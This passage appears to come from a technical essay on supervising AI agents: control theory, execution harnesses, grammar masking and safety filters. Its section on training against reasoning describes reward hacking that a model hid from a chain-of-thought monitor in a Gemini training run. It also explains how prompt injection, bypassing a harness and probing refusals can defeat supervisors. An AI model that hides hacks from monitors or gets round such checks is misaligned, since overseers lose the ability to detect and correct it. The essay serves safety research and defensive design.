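The calculation describes an unlucky case. When the predictor assigns 90 per cent to the alternating regime, the source is in that regime nine times out of ten. Someone who knew the regime would have an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits, less than the predictor's 0.29 bits. The predictor is therefore not overconfident on average. But an operator has to act on the case at hand, and someone who wants to mislead an agent can choose a text that makes the wrong regime look likely.

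It also assumes that the signal is correct. At 80 per cent fidelity, one report in five is wrong, and a wrong report of "alternating" would raise the predictor's weight on that regime from 90 to 97 per cent.

In practice, nobody knows a sensor's exact fidelity, and it can change with the data, as the averaging probe's did between short and long prompts. Corielli also assumes that the predictor has learned how to interpret the signal, but a language model may give too little weight to a correct database result in its context.

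### Self-checking

Corielli concludes that a predictor can't measure the sufficiency gap from its own probabilities. If queried for its confidence that the next symbol is 0, the perfect predictor would again output 95 per cent in either regime, because the text is the same.

An agent that makes a bank transfer can be in a similar position. Suppose the payment tool returns "request accepted" whether or not the bank later rejects the transfer. Neither the agent nor a more capable model reading the same conversation can determine from it whether the money arrived.

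Self-checking can still help, because real language models often make poor use of the text they have, a kind of error the toy model leaves out by design. If the tool had returned "insufficient funds" and the agent had overlooked it, a second reading could catch the mistake. However, self-checking can't supply missing evidence.

An agent can also check its work by querying the bank, which does provide new evidence. But the operator has to rely on the agent to make the query and report the result accurately. If the harness makes the query instead, the operator doesn't depend on the agent's account.

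### Training against a sensor's reading

In the linear model, the instrument fixes the matrix C, and the control inputs can't change it. An aeroplane's altimeter, for example, works the same way however the pilot flies. But training produces both a language model's behaviour and what it writes about that behaviour, so it can change the relation between them. If training penalises certain words in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour or by leaving out the words.

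Google reported an accidental example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), states that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent. Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

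Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, of which 112 were silent. If the total rose by the same 26 per cent, there would be 1,260 at the end, of which about 459 were silent, about four times as many. The estimate is rough because the 26 per cent refers to suspicious features, not confirmed hacks. But a developer who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse.

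The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused them to fall in the other run. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, because other kinds of training can also make it less informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, as a company might do to save money, without penalising it for revealing anything. Another model rated the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On a set of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

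They then tried to reverse such losses by rewarding informative reasoning. For each prompt, the model produces several pairs of reasoning and output. To score a pair, they divide the output's probability given its own reasoning by its average probability across all the reasoning texts for that prompt. The reward is the logarithm of this ratio, divided by the output's length. For example, if a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three others, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero.

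This method never uses a monitor's verdict, so it doesn't show the model what a particular monitor looks for. On the science questions, it recovered 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in reasoning length.

Anwar and colleagues also applied it to a small model that they had trained to pass visible programming tests and keep any hacks out of its reasoning. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected 1.4 per cent of the hacks before the new training and 37.4 per cent after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Lengthening the reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9 per cent.

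The reward also has a limitation that matters for Davies and Bearman's fifth condition: reasoning that merely rehearses the final code can earn a high reward because it makes that code very predictable. A monitor that already has the code would learn nothing from such reasoning. The rehearsal could still be useful as a warning before the agent acts.

To count the hacks, Anwar and colleagues needed evidence that didn't depend on the model's reasoning, so they ran each program on a second set of tests that the model had not seen. Training had rewarded the model for passing the visible tests, so passing them no longer showed that a program worked. The hidden tests were still informative because they didn't affect the reward.

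## Supervisors outside the model and the actions they can refuse

A supervisor can refuse an action before an agent takes it, whereas hidden tests reveal cheating only afterward. In the 1980s, control theorists worked out what such refusals can guarantee, and their theory covers systems that choose at random. A supervisor can therefore guarantee that an agent follows some rules, even if nobody can steer the agent's model with certainty.

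### Events that a supervisor can prevent

Ramadge and Wonham, in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), survey a theory they developed for systems such as factories and communication networks. The system being controlled, called the plant, produces events one after another. A supervisor can prevent controllable events, such as a machine starting, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down.

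After every event, the supervisor decides which controllable events to allow next. The plant then produces one of these or an uncontrollable event. The supervisor can't force any event to occur. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that the theory uses the word "supervisor" because a "controller" conventionally forces a plant to act. They also allow the plant's next event to be determined "by internal chance". The theory deals with which sequences of events can occur, not their probabilities, so its guarantees hold for every random draw.

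Ramadge and Wonham give the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is for one animal only, and the supervisor can close all of them except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution lets either animal leave first. While the cat is out, the supervisor keeps the mouse shut in its room. While the mouse is out, the supervisor keeps the cat shut in and limits the mouse to three rooms from which it can get back. The supervisor doesn't need to predict where the animals will go.

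### When a suitable supervisor exists

A specification K is the set of event sequences that are allowed. Let L be the set of all sequences that the plant can produce without a supervisor, K̄ the set of all beginnings of sequences in K, and Σᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. K is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄.

If the plant can produce an uncontrollable event after any beginning of an allowed sequence, the sequence with that event added must also be the beginning of an allowed sequence. Otherwise, the plant can break the specification through an event the supervisor cannot refuse.

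The second condition matters when the supervisor misses some events. Let P(s) be the part of a sequence s that the supervisor observes. K is observable if, for any two sequences s and s′ in K̄ with P(s) = P(s′) and any controllable event σ,

sσ ∈ K̄ and s′σ ∈ L together imply s′σ ∈ K̄.

If two histories look the same to the supervisor, K must not allow an event after one and forbid it after the other. This condition always holds when the supervisor observes every event.

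*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) restates the central theorem that a supervisor can restrict the plant to exactly the sequences in K̄ if and only if K is both controllable and observable.

Kalman used "observable" and "controllable" to describe a plant. Here they describe a specification in relation to a plant, so the same plant can have some specifications that are observable and controllable and others that are not.

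If a specification isn't controllable, it has a largest controllable part, which a program can compute. A supervisor that enforces this part keeps the system within the specification and forbids as little as possible. If this part is empty, no supervisor can enforce the specification.

Wonham and colleagues point out that there may be no such best solution when the supervisor misses some events. Suppose an agent must not send external emails after reading a confidential folder. The supervisor can withhold access to the folder but can't observe whether the agent reads it. It could grant access and refuse all external emails, or allow external emails and withhold access. Neither policy allows everything the other does, and a policy that allowed both access and external emails would let the agent break the rule.

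### Which rules a supervisor can enforce on an agent

In a typical agent, the model proposes a tool call, the harness executes it and the tool returns a result. The harness receives a proposal only after the model has written it and can't choose what the tool returns, so proposals and results are uncontrollable events. Execution is controllable. Consider three specifications:

- "No deployment runs before a person has approved it" is controllable, because the supervisor can refuse to run the deployment.
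- "The model never proposes a deployment before approval" is not controllable.
- "No test ever fails" is not controllable either, since nobody can prevent a test from failing once it is running. The largest controllable part of this specification is never to run the tests.

The guarantee about deployments doesn't depend on how the model generates text, so it holds even if sampling produces a one-in-a-million token, nobody can calculate which prompt leads to which output, and an attacker has written half of the context. An operator can therefore supervise an agent reliably in this respect even though its model isn't controllable in Kalman's sense. But refusing actions can't produce a working patch if the model never proposes one.

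For the same reason, it is easier to enforce what an agent must not do than what it must do. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) turn rules about sequences of tool calls into small automata that check each call before it runs. A rule can, for example, require approval before a refund and cap the amount. But if a rule requires a message to the customer after every refund, the program has no call to refuse while the session continues, because the message may still come. If the session ends without it, the program can only record a failure.

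Tong and Cai study supervisors that can force events, such as an emergency shutdown that takes precedence over all other events, including uncontrollable ones. A harness could likewise send the customer's message itself. Such supervisors are harder to design when they cannot observe some events, because a forced action has to be right for every history that looks the same to the supervisor.

Separate rules can also conflict. If one supervisor refuses the tests until the security scan has run and another refuses the scan until the tests have run, neither the tests nor the scan can run. Ramadge and Wonham show that supervisors that individually allow a task to finish may together block it. Xiao and colleagues therefore check their rules for conflicts.

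### Five places to put a supervisor

Developers can try to restrict an agent at five points between its instructions and its effects on the world.

| Place | What it can observe | What it can refuse | Who can tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The text in the context | Nothing | Anyone whose text enters the context |
| The activations | The model's internal numbers at each token | No particular action, though it can make one less likely or halt the run | Whoever runs the model; outside text can shift the readings |
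| Between scores and sampling | The text so far and every token's score | Any next token, provided at least one remains | Whoever runs the sampling program |
| Between proposal and execution | Complete calls with their arguments, earlier calls and results | Any call that goes through the harness | Whoever can change the harness, including an agent with write access to it |
| The environment's permissions | The account and the operation it requests | Any operation that the permissions cover, by whatever route it arrives | Administrators and anyone who has their credentials |

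*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) describes a rule in the prompt, such as "never deploy without approval", as only a request to the model, because attackers can write into the same context. Such a rule can still make violations rarer, which leaves fewer for later supervisors to stop.

An outsider cannot reach a rule that acts on activations, but as with Cheng and Amo Alonso's probes, such a rule does not guarantee anything about the text.

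A supervisor that checks each action after the model proposes it and before it is executed is best placed to enforce rules about actions, because it receives the whole call and can keep a record of earlier ones. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or scores, so the same rules can work with different models. The checks can also be fast. Xiao and colleagues report that theirs took a tiny fraction of the time per call that language-model judges and similar safeguards needed, and achieved competitive results on four benchmarks.

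Permissions usually don't depend on what has already happened. As Gu and Zhu note, an agent can usually reuse a permission once it has been granted, so the right to deploy covers the tenth deployment as well as the first. The advantage of permissions is that they also apply to calls that bypass the harness. If a database account has no right to delete records, a hidden script that uses the account can't delete them either. Permissions and a harness work best together. The permissions make the harness the only route to dangerous tools, and the harness controls when the agent may use them.

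### Blocking tokens before sampling

A supervisor that acts on the scores can prevent some proposals. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) describes the usual procedure:

1. From the text so far, a program works out which tokens could legally come next.
2. It lowers the scores of all other tokens so that sampling can't select them. This is called masking.
3. After the draw, it updates its record of the text and repeats the process for the next token.

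If a grammar enforced during decoding allows only "test" or "staging" as the target of a tool call, the model can't write a call that targets "production". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that computing the masks that block disallowed tokens takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token.

The model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a formal language. In the call foo(x="bar"), a single token may contain the variable name, the equals sign and the opening quotation mark, so the program has to handle many such combinations.

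Enforcing a grammar during decoding guarantees only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that masking limits what the decoder can emit without changing the probabilities the model assigns, and that it does not guarantee that the text will end or that a generated program is correct. If the grammar lets an agent write a script as free text, the script may contain a command that the grammar forbids elsewhere.

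Masking can also lead the model to produce text that it would rarely have written otherwise. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masked sampling generally doesn't produce legal outputs in the same proportions as unmasked sampling. Suppose a model starts a command with "send" 90 per cent of the time and with "save" 10 per cent. Everything it writes after "save" is legal, but only 1 per cent of what it writes after "send" is. If a harness discarded illegal commands and sampled again, about 8 per cent of the accepted commands would start with "send". With masking, 90 per cent would, because the mask allows "send" as long as it has at least one legal continuation. Later masks then restrict the model to continuations to which it assigns low probability.

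However, a harness that refuses complete calls may have to send proposals back many times, which masking never has to do.

### Approvals that an agent can spend only once

Gu and Zhu design a supervisor that sits between the proposal of an action and its execution. It keeps its records in a Petri net, a diagram of places, which hold marks, and transitions, which represent actions or events. A transition can fire only if the places leading into it hold the marks it needs. When it fires, it removes those marks and adds marks to the places it leads to. The current distribution of marks, called the marking, is the state that the harness tracks.

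For example, a person's approval adds one mark to an "approved" place, and a deployment removes one. If the place starts empty, then at every moment

unspent approvals = approvals given − deployments run ≥ 0.

Each deployment uses up one approval, so three approvals allow at most three deployments. An "approved" flag would be weaker, because an agent could reuse it for every deployment. Each approval can also include a digital fingerprint of the approved software, so that the agent can't use an approval for one version to deploy another.

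The harness executes a proposal only if it passes four checks:

1. The interface can match the proposal to a transition in the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, for example because the recipient is on an approved list.
3. The marking contains the marks that the transition needs.
4. The supervisor permits the transition.

The checks don't depend on whether a message looks malicious. If someone hides the instruction "deploy immediately" in an issue description and the model follows it, the supervisor still blocks the deployment because the approval mark is missing, however persuasive the wording.

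Gu and Zhu simulated such injections with a scripted agent, running 10,000 episodes at each of several injection rates. The script also proposed actions too early by mistake. With the harness, there were no unauthorised deployments and every task finished, but the harness refused harmless proposals about 1.5 times per episode. A simulated classifier that blocked most injected requests still allowed unauthorised deployments in about 15 per cent of episodes without injections, because it did not screen for premature proposals. The script always moved on after a refusal, which a real model might not do.

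### Refusing early enough

A supervisor can act too late if it refuses only the calls that would themselves break a rule. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues prove in *Comparing Controlled System Synthesis and Suppression Enforcement* that, for rules of the form "this must never happen", suppressing actions at run time allows the same sequences as removing the bad behaviour from the system beforehand. They assume that every action is controllable. If some actions aren't, the supervisor also has to refuse harmless steps that could lead to a violation it can't stop.

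Gu and Zhu compute which steps these are:

1. Start with every marking that the system can reach, except the forbidden ones.
2. Remove any marking from which an uncontrollable event can lead outside the remaining set.
3. Remove any marking from which the task can no longer finish without leaving the set. Stopping or handing over to a person counts as finishing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

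The supervisor permits exactly those actions that lead to a remaining marking. It is "maximally permissive", meaning any other supervisor that is safe and always leaves a way to finish permits only some of these actions.

They apply this to an agent that writes a software patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and releases the patch. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. Once a rollout starts, the deployment infrastructure completes it without further action from the agent. The table compares five designs.

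| Design | Can the supervisor stop a started rollout from completing? | Reachable markings | Can the agent release anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout goes live on completion | Yes | 27 | No |
| The same, and the agent can abort | Yes | 28 | No |
| The same, and freezes can end | Yes | 30 | Yes |
| The same, with a realistic rollout | No | 30 | No |
| Completed rollout waits for a separate "publish" step | No | 32 | Yes |

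In the designs where freezes never end, an approval given just before an incident might never be usable, so the task could get stuck. The supervisor avoids this by preventing such approvals.

The realistic one-step rollout fails for a different reason. Once the rollout starts, an incident can occur and the rollout can then complete, and the supervisor can prevent neither. The agent can abort, but nothing ensures that it does so in time. The supervisor's only safe option is to block every rollout from starting, even when there is no freeze. If the person's decision is also uncontrollable, as it would be in practice, no supervisor can both ensure safety and always leave a way to finish.

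A separate "publish" step solves the problem. If an incident occurs during the rollout, the supervisor refuses to publish the finished release until the freeze ends. No supervisor could do this with the one-step rollout, because there would be no action left to refuse when the incident occurred.

The release agent is small enough for a program to check every marking. Checking quickly gets harder in larger systems, since ten machines with five states each have almost 10 million joint states. The structure of the net enforces simple counting rules, such as one approval per deployment, without a program having to check every marking.

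### Why refusing less can hinder an agent more

In a factory, an event that the supervisor forbids doesn't happen. A language model receives the refusal as an error message and may output the same action again, and each attempt requires another call to the model.

Gu and Zhu show with a small example that the maximally permissive supervisor can waste many more calls than a stricter one. An agent can go to its goal directly or through a room. The room is safe, but the agent may propose a dangerous action there, which the supervisor refuses. At the start, the agent proposes entering the room with probability a. Whenever it is in the room, it proposes the dangerous action with probability b. In both places, it otherwise proposes going to the goal.

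The maximally permissive supervisor lets the agent enter, so the expected number of calls is 1 + a/(1 − b). A stricter supervisor refuses entry, which makes the expected number 1/(1 − a). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the expected number is 6 under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the strict one. If an injected instruction raises b to 0.99, the expected number rises to 51 under the permissive supervisor and stays at 2 under the strict one.

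If the agent is limited to ten calls, wasted calls can cause a run to fail. When a is 0.5 and b is 0.9, the agent runs out of calls in about 19 per cent of runs under the permissive supervisor and 0.1 per cent under the strict one.

A stricter supervisor can also require more calls. If a is 0.99 and b is 0.01, the strict supervisor needs 100 calls and the permissive one needs 2. The best choice depends on what the agent tends to propose, which an operator can only estimate. Gu and Zhu's method therefore starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and refuses a further action only if allowing it would require more calls, on average, than refusing it. A wrong estimate can waste calls but can't make the system unsafe, because the method never permits anything the original supervisor refuses.

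In the release example, the agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose that when the tests have run but the scan hasn't, the agent proposes deploying prematurely with probability h and running the scan otherwise. The supervisor could avoid this situation by refusing to let the agent run the tests until the scan has run.

Gu and Zhu assume that 15 per cent of the agent's other proposals are invalid. When both checks are still to be done, the agent therefore proposes each with probability 0.425. Once the scan is done, it proposes the tests with probability 0.85. Putting the scan first reduces the number of refusals if

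1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425.

The terms on the left are the expected number of proposals needed to get the second check done, with the tests first and with the scan first. Their difference is the expected number of proposals saved by putting the scan first. The term on the right is the expected number of extra proposals needed if the supervisor refuses the tests when the agent proposes them and waits for the scan. The inequality holds when h is greater than 43/60, or about 72 per cent.

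Under the maximally permissive supervisor, premature requests cause 4.4 extra refusals per run if h is 0.9 and 24.4 if h is 0.98. With the scan first, they cause 1.2 at either value. The threshold depends on the agent's invalid proposals and would be two thirds if it made none.

These calculations assume that the agent's probabilities depend only on the marking, so a refusal doesn't change what it proposes next. A real model might adjust its next call after reading the error message, repeat the same call forever or stop before finishing the task. Its behaviour would change the number of wasted calls but not the safety guarantee.

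### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The proof of safety is about the Petri net. Gu and Zhu show that it carries over to the running system under four assumptions, each of which can fail:

1. The net starts in agreement with the real system. This fails if it starts with an approval that nobody gave.
2. Every admitted call and outside event changes the real system in the way that the net records. This fails if the interface mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy.
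3. Every marking that the net doesn't forbid corresponds only to safe states of the real system. This fails if the designers forgot to forbid markings in which a password has leaked.
4. No action or event bypasses the harness. This fails if the agent can call the deployment service directly from a shell, or if an incident freezes releases and nobody informs the harness.

Designers have to get the starting state and the forbidden markings right when they write the net. The second assumption depends on the interface, which Gu and Zhu consider the part most prone to error. The interface has to turn free text and complicated arguments into one of a few transitions.

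For the fourth assumption, an operator can isolate the agent and let only a trusted program hold the credentials for dangerous tools. This keeps the agent from bypassing the harness, but doesn't ensure that reports of outside events arrive in time. A late report of an incident looks the same to the harness as one that arrives on time, so the harness has to check the source for a freeze before it admits a release.

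### Harm through permitted actions

Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only which actions occur, in what order and how often. An agent with permission to send an email can put a password in it. A patch with a backdoor can pass the tests, and a person can approve it without noticing. The net allows both sequences of actions. Only the validator and any checks built into the workflow examine the contents, and Gu and Zhu don't analyse how reliable the validator is.

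A supervisor can easily check some arguments exactly, for example by testing whether an amount is below a limit or a recipient is on a list. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) contrasts such checks with rules about meaning. For example, only a fallible judge can decide whether a message contains personal information. A supervisor can apply the judge's verdict without exception, but the rule is only as reliable as the verdict. Learned supervisors that estimate harm have the same limitation.

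Refusals can also give information away. Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent try to publish a finished release and the harness refuses. The agent can infer that there is probably a freeze, and therefore an incident, and pass this on in a later call that the harness permits. Gu and Zhu's harness doesn't show the agent which actions it would allow, but the agent can find out by trying them one at a time. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) considers an intruder who watches a supervisor's decisions as it issues them. It shows how to compute supervisors whose decisions don't reveal that the plant is in a secret state, whenever such supervisors exist. The method needs a finite model of the plant and of what the intruder can observe.

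### Whether a simple gate has enough variety

A gate that can only allow or refuse may seem too simple to control a language model, which can write an almost unlimited number of different texts. The law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby published in 1956, supports this objection. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes his statement that "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D the disturbance.

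*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the law as an inequality:

V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R).

V is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, E is the environment, R is the regulator, and E′ is what remains after regulation. For example, a house might face eight possible outdoor temperatures and have a heater with two settings. At either setting, each outdoor temperature produces a different indoor one. In bits, the inequality is V(E′) ≥ 3 − 1 = 2, so there will be at least four different indoor temperatures, whatever rule controls the heater.

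A gate with two responses can stop eight kinds of unauthorised deployment, because refusing any of them leads to the same outcome, which is that nothing gets deployed. The calculation for the heater doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, and a refusal breaks that assumption. A gate therefore doesn't violate the law, and it doesn't need a separate response for every text the model might write.

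The law does identify a real weakness when the gate has no effective response. In the one-step rollout, the supervisor can control neither the incident nor the completion of the rollout, so being able to refuse other calls doesn't help. The "publish" step gives the supervisor a response when it needs one.

A gate also needs enough information to choose the right response. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* quotes another of Ashby's results, that the capacity of a regulator's information channel limits how much it can regulate. A judge that reports only a score from 1 to 5 conveys at most 2.32 bits per response. A gate that receives only a tool's name can't distinguish an email containing a password from any other email, so it has to allow both or refuse both. Ramadge and Wonham's observability condition fails in the same situation.

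*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do, and applies the law to what it will do. A harness that can refuse any call will still let through every export of customer data if its rules cover only deployments. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a one-off audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit ends. A gate checks every call, but it can enforce a legal requirement only if its records contain something that corresponds to the requirement and that it can use to refuse a call.

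## Supervisors that predict harm and substitute a safe action

Refusing an action helps only if doing nothing is safe and the harm isn't already unavoidable. Both conditions can fail in a moving car. If a model steers towards an obstacle and a supervisor only refuses its commands, the car keeps going and hits the obstacle. Control engineers therefore use safety filters, which predict the effects of an action and replace it with a safe one if it is dangerous. A safety filter can't be more reliable than its predictions, which can come from hand-written rules, logs of earlier runs or a simulator.

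### The point of no return

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), tested an AI agent on a shopping cart with seven items. The total had to be under $50 at checkout, and the agent could remove five of the items before then. The table follows one run by a Llama model. The last column, calculated from the prices, gives the lowest total the agent could still have reached.

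| Items removed | Latest item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The third removal made failure certain, although the agent still had two removals left. A supervisor at the checkout could have refused the purchase, but by then it couldn't have rescued the task.

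A safety filter has three parts:

- The safe set contains every state from which some series of actions avoids failure. Here, these are the carts with less than $50 in the last column.
- The monitor tests whether a proposed action would leave the system in the safe set.
- The fallback policy supplies another action if it would not.

This monitor does more than read and report, because its result decides which action the system takes.

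Pandya and colleagues define the safe set with a margin ℓ, which measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a state is

V = max over policies (min over time ℓ),

which is the smallest margin along the best available path. A state is safe if V is at least zero. The monitor calculates the same quantity for a path that starts with the proposed action and calls it Q. If Q is positive, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q. If the margin is $50 minus the total at checkout, the third removal had a Q of −$0.99. Removing the $209.99 item instead would have had a Q of $18.54.

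Gu and Zhu's Petri-net harness also blocks steps that could make a violation unavoidable, but it finds them by listing every state of a small system. For physical systems with known equations, engineers can use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach danger. For example, a rule might cap a car's speed towards a wall, in metres per second, at half its distance from the wall in metres. The car could then approach at 10 metres per second from 20 metres away, but only at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away. *Physical AI* (2026) lists the conditions for guaranteeing safety this way, including a safe starting state, correct equations, strong enough controls and consistent timing.

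Nobody has such equations for an agent that edits files or shops online. Its supervisor has to get its predictions elsewhere.

### Rules written by people

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for safety rules. Each rule names a triggering event, the conditions to check and a response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, make the model reconsider or carry out a predefined action. One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant. Another sets minimum distances for following and overtaking when a self-driving car comes within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead.

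With these rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, compared with up to 79 per cent of the tasks in a category without them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks being tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 71 per cent of the hazards.

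Wang and colleagues report that the rules intercepted more than 90 per cent of cases in tests with risky code. Their category totals add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 the agent tried to run. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, where inspection showed that the agent hadn't written the dangerous code. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run.

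A rule can act early only if its author knows which earlier step to watch. The robot's rule works because its author knew that the moment before pouring is the last chance to save the laptop.

### Risk estimates from past runs

A supervisor can also learn from logs which steps tend to precede harm. *Pro²Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) describes each state of a system by a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often past runs moved from one state to another. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The supervisor uses the chain to calculate the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold.

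In their example, the unsafe state is a fork inside a running microwave. The estimated risk is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is inside. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the supervisor intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

The table shows results for household tasks. A run could both complete its task and pass through an unsafe state.

| Supervisor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
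|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| AgentSpec rules | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Pro²Guard, stops the agent above 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Pro²Guard, stops the agent above 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Pro²Guard, stops the agent above 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Pro²Guard, asks the model to reconsider above 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Wang and Sun's headline result is a 93.6 per cent reduction in unsafe runs, from 40.6 to 2.6 per cent of runs. The same setting also cut completed tasks by more than four fifths. With a threshold of 50 per cent, Pro²Guard did worse than the hand-written rules on both measures.

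In seven simulated driving scenarios, an alarm with a risk threshold of 30 per cent warned of every violation between 0.8 and 38.7 seconds ahead. But in the one scenario for which Wang and Sun list the estimated risks, the estimated collision risk was 42 per cent even when the car was moving and no pedestrian or vehicle with priority was ahead. The alarm would therefore have been on in every listed state before the car arrived or crashed, so it would have predicted any collision without helping the car decide when to brake.

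Wang and Sun also give a statistical guarantee that the estimated risk is close to the true risk. In an example with ten states, an accuracy of 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence requires about 1,087 observed transitions from one of the states. The guarantee applies to the agent that produced the logs. The Markov chain combines the agent's behaviour with that of its environment, so it may underestimate the risk if the operator switches to another model or an attacker hijacks the agent.

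### A bound that holds for any agent

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, remove the agent's habits from the calculation. They use logs only to estimate what each action does in each state, then assume that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action. With k steps left, the highest possible risk in state s is

V_k(s) = max over a, q of Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′).

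Here a is a permitted action, s′ is a possible next state, and q is any set of transition probabilities that the logs don't rule out. For n observations of an action in a state, the probabilities in q may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of

β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)),

where m is the number of possible results, R is the number of state-action pairs with an uncertain result, and δ is the accepted chance that the bounds are wrong.

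Suppose an action has two possible results and caused harm in 1 per cent of 1,000 observations. With R = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.11. At most half of β can be added to the probability of harm, because the probability of the other result must fall by the same amount. The supervisor must therefore allow for a 6.5 per cent risk of harm. With 100,000 observations, the figure would be about 1.5 per cent. If the logs contain too few observations of an action, the supervisor assumes the worst result that the designers listed as possible. A program then forbids actions one at a time until the total risk is within a chosen limit.

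In a test with a simulated file system, the outcome depended on how the supervisor treated unfamiliar actions. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A supervisor that estimated risk directly from the observed frequencies certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm in every trial. Baheri and Wei's supervisor blocked the dangerous actions while forbidding only 4.2 per cent of state-action pairs.

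They then ran seven agents under the same supervisor, six of them built on small Qwen2.5 models. None of the 1,050 supervised runs ended in harm, whereas up to 84.7 per cent of an agent's runs did without the supervisor.

Here, after the supervisor blocked a premature change of permissions, the 3-billion-parameter model often went back for the confirmation it had skipped, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. Gu and Zhu's calculations, by contrast, assumed that a refusal doesn't change what an agent proposes next. At temperature zero, the smallest model always started with the forbidden call and never completed the task.

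The bound relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that stopping is always possible and safe, which isn't true of the moving car. It also assumes that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If the rest of the history can shift the probabilities by a total of η, the risk bound may rise by as much as Tη/2 over T steps. Runs in the file-system test had up to ten steps, so an η of 0.08 could add 40 percentage points. Baheri and Wei found an apparent shift of 0.08 in the logs, but chance alone could have produced one of 0.20, so they couldn't rule out a shift large enough to make the bound useless.

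### A learned monitor with a way to recover

A short list of yes-or-no facts can't describe a car's path around obstacles. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to read a text description of the scene and estimate Q for each action. They trained it in a simulator with the rule

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, best Q at the next step),

where ℓ is the margin after the action and γ is a number below 1 that helps the training converge. When γ is close to 1, an action scores well only if the next state is safe and a safe continuation exists. The same estimates serve as both monitor and fallback policy.

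When this model chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8 per cent. A version that received the car's exact position failed in 13.2 per cent, so having to read the scene from text explains only some of the failures. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed in 59.4 per cent, though current models might do much better.

The monitor overestimated its fallback policy's ability to recover. It approved 44 per cent of the actions from which that policy then failed to recover.

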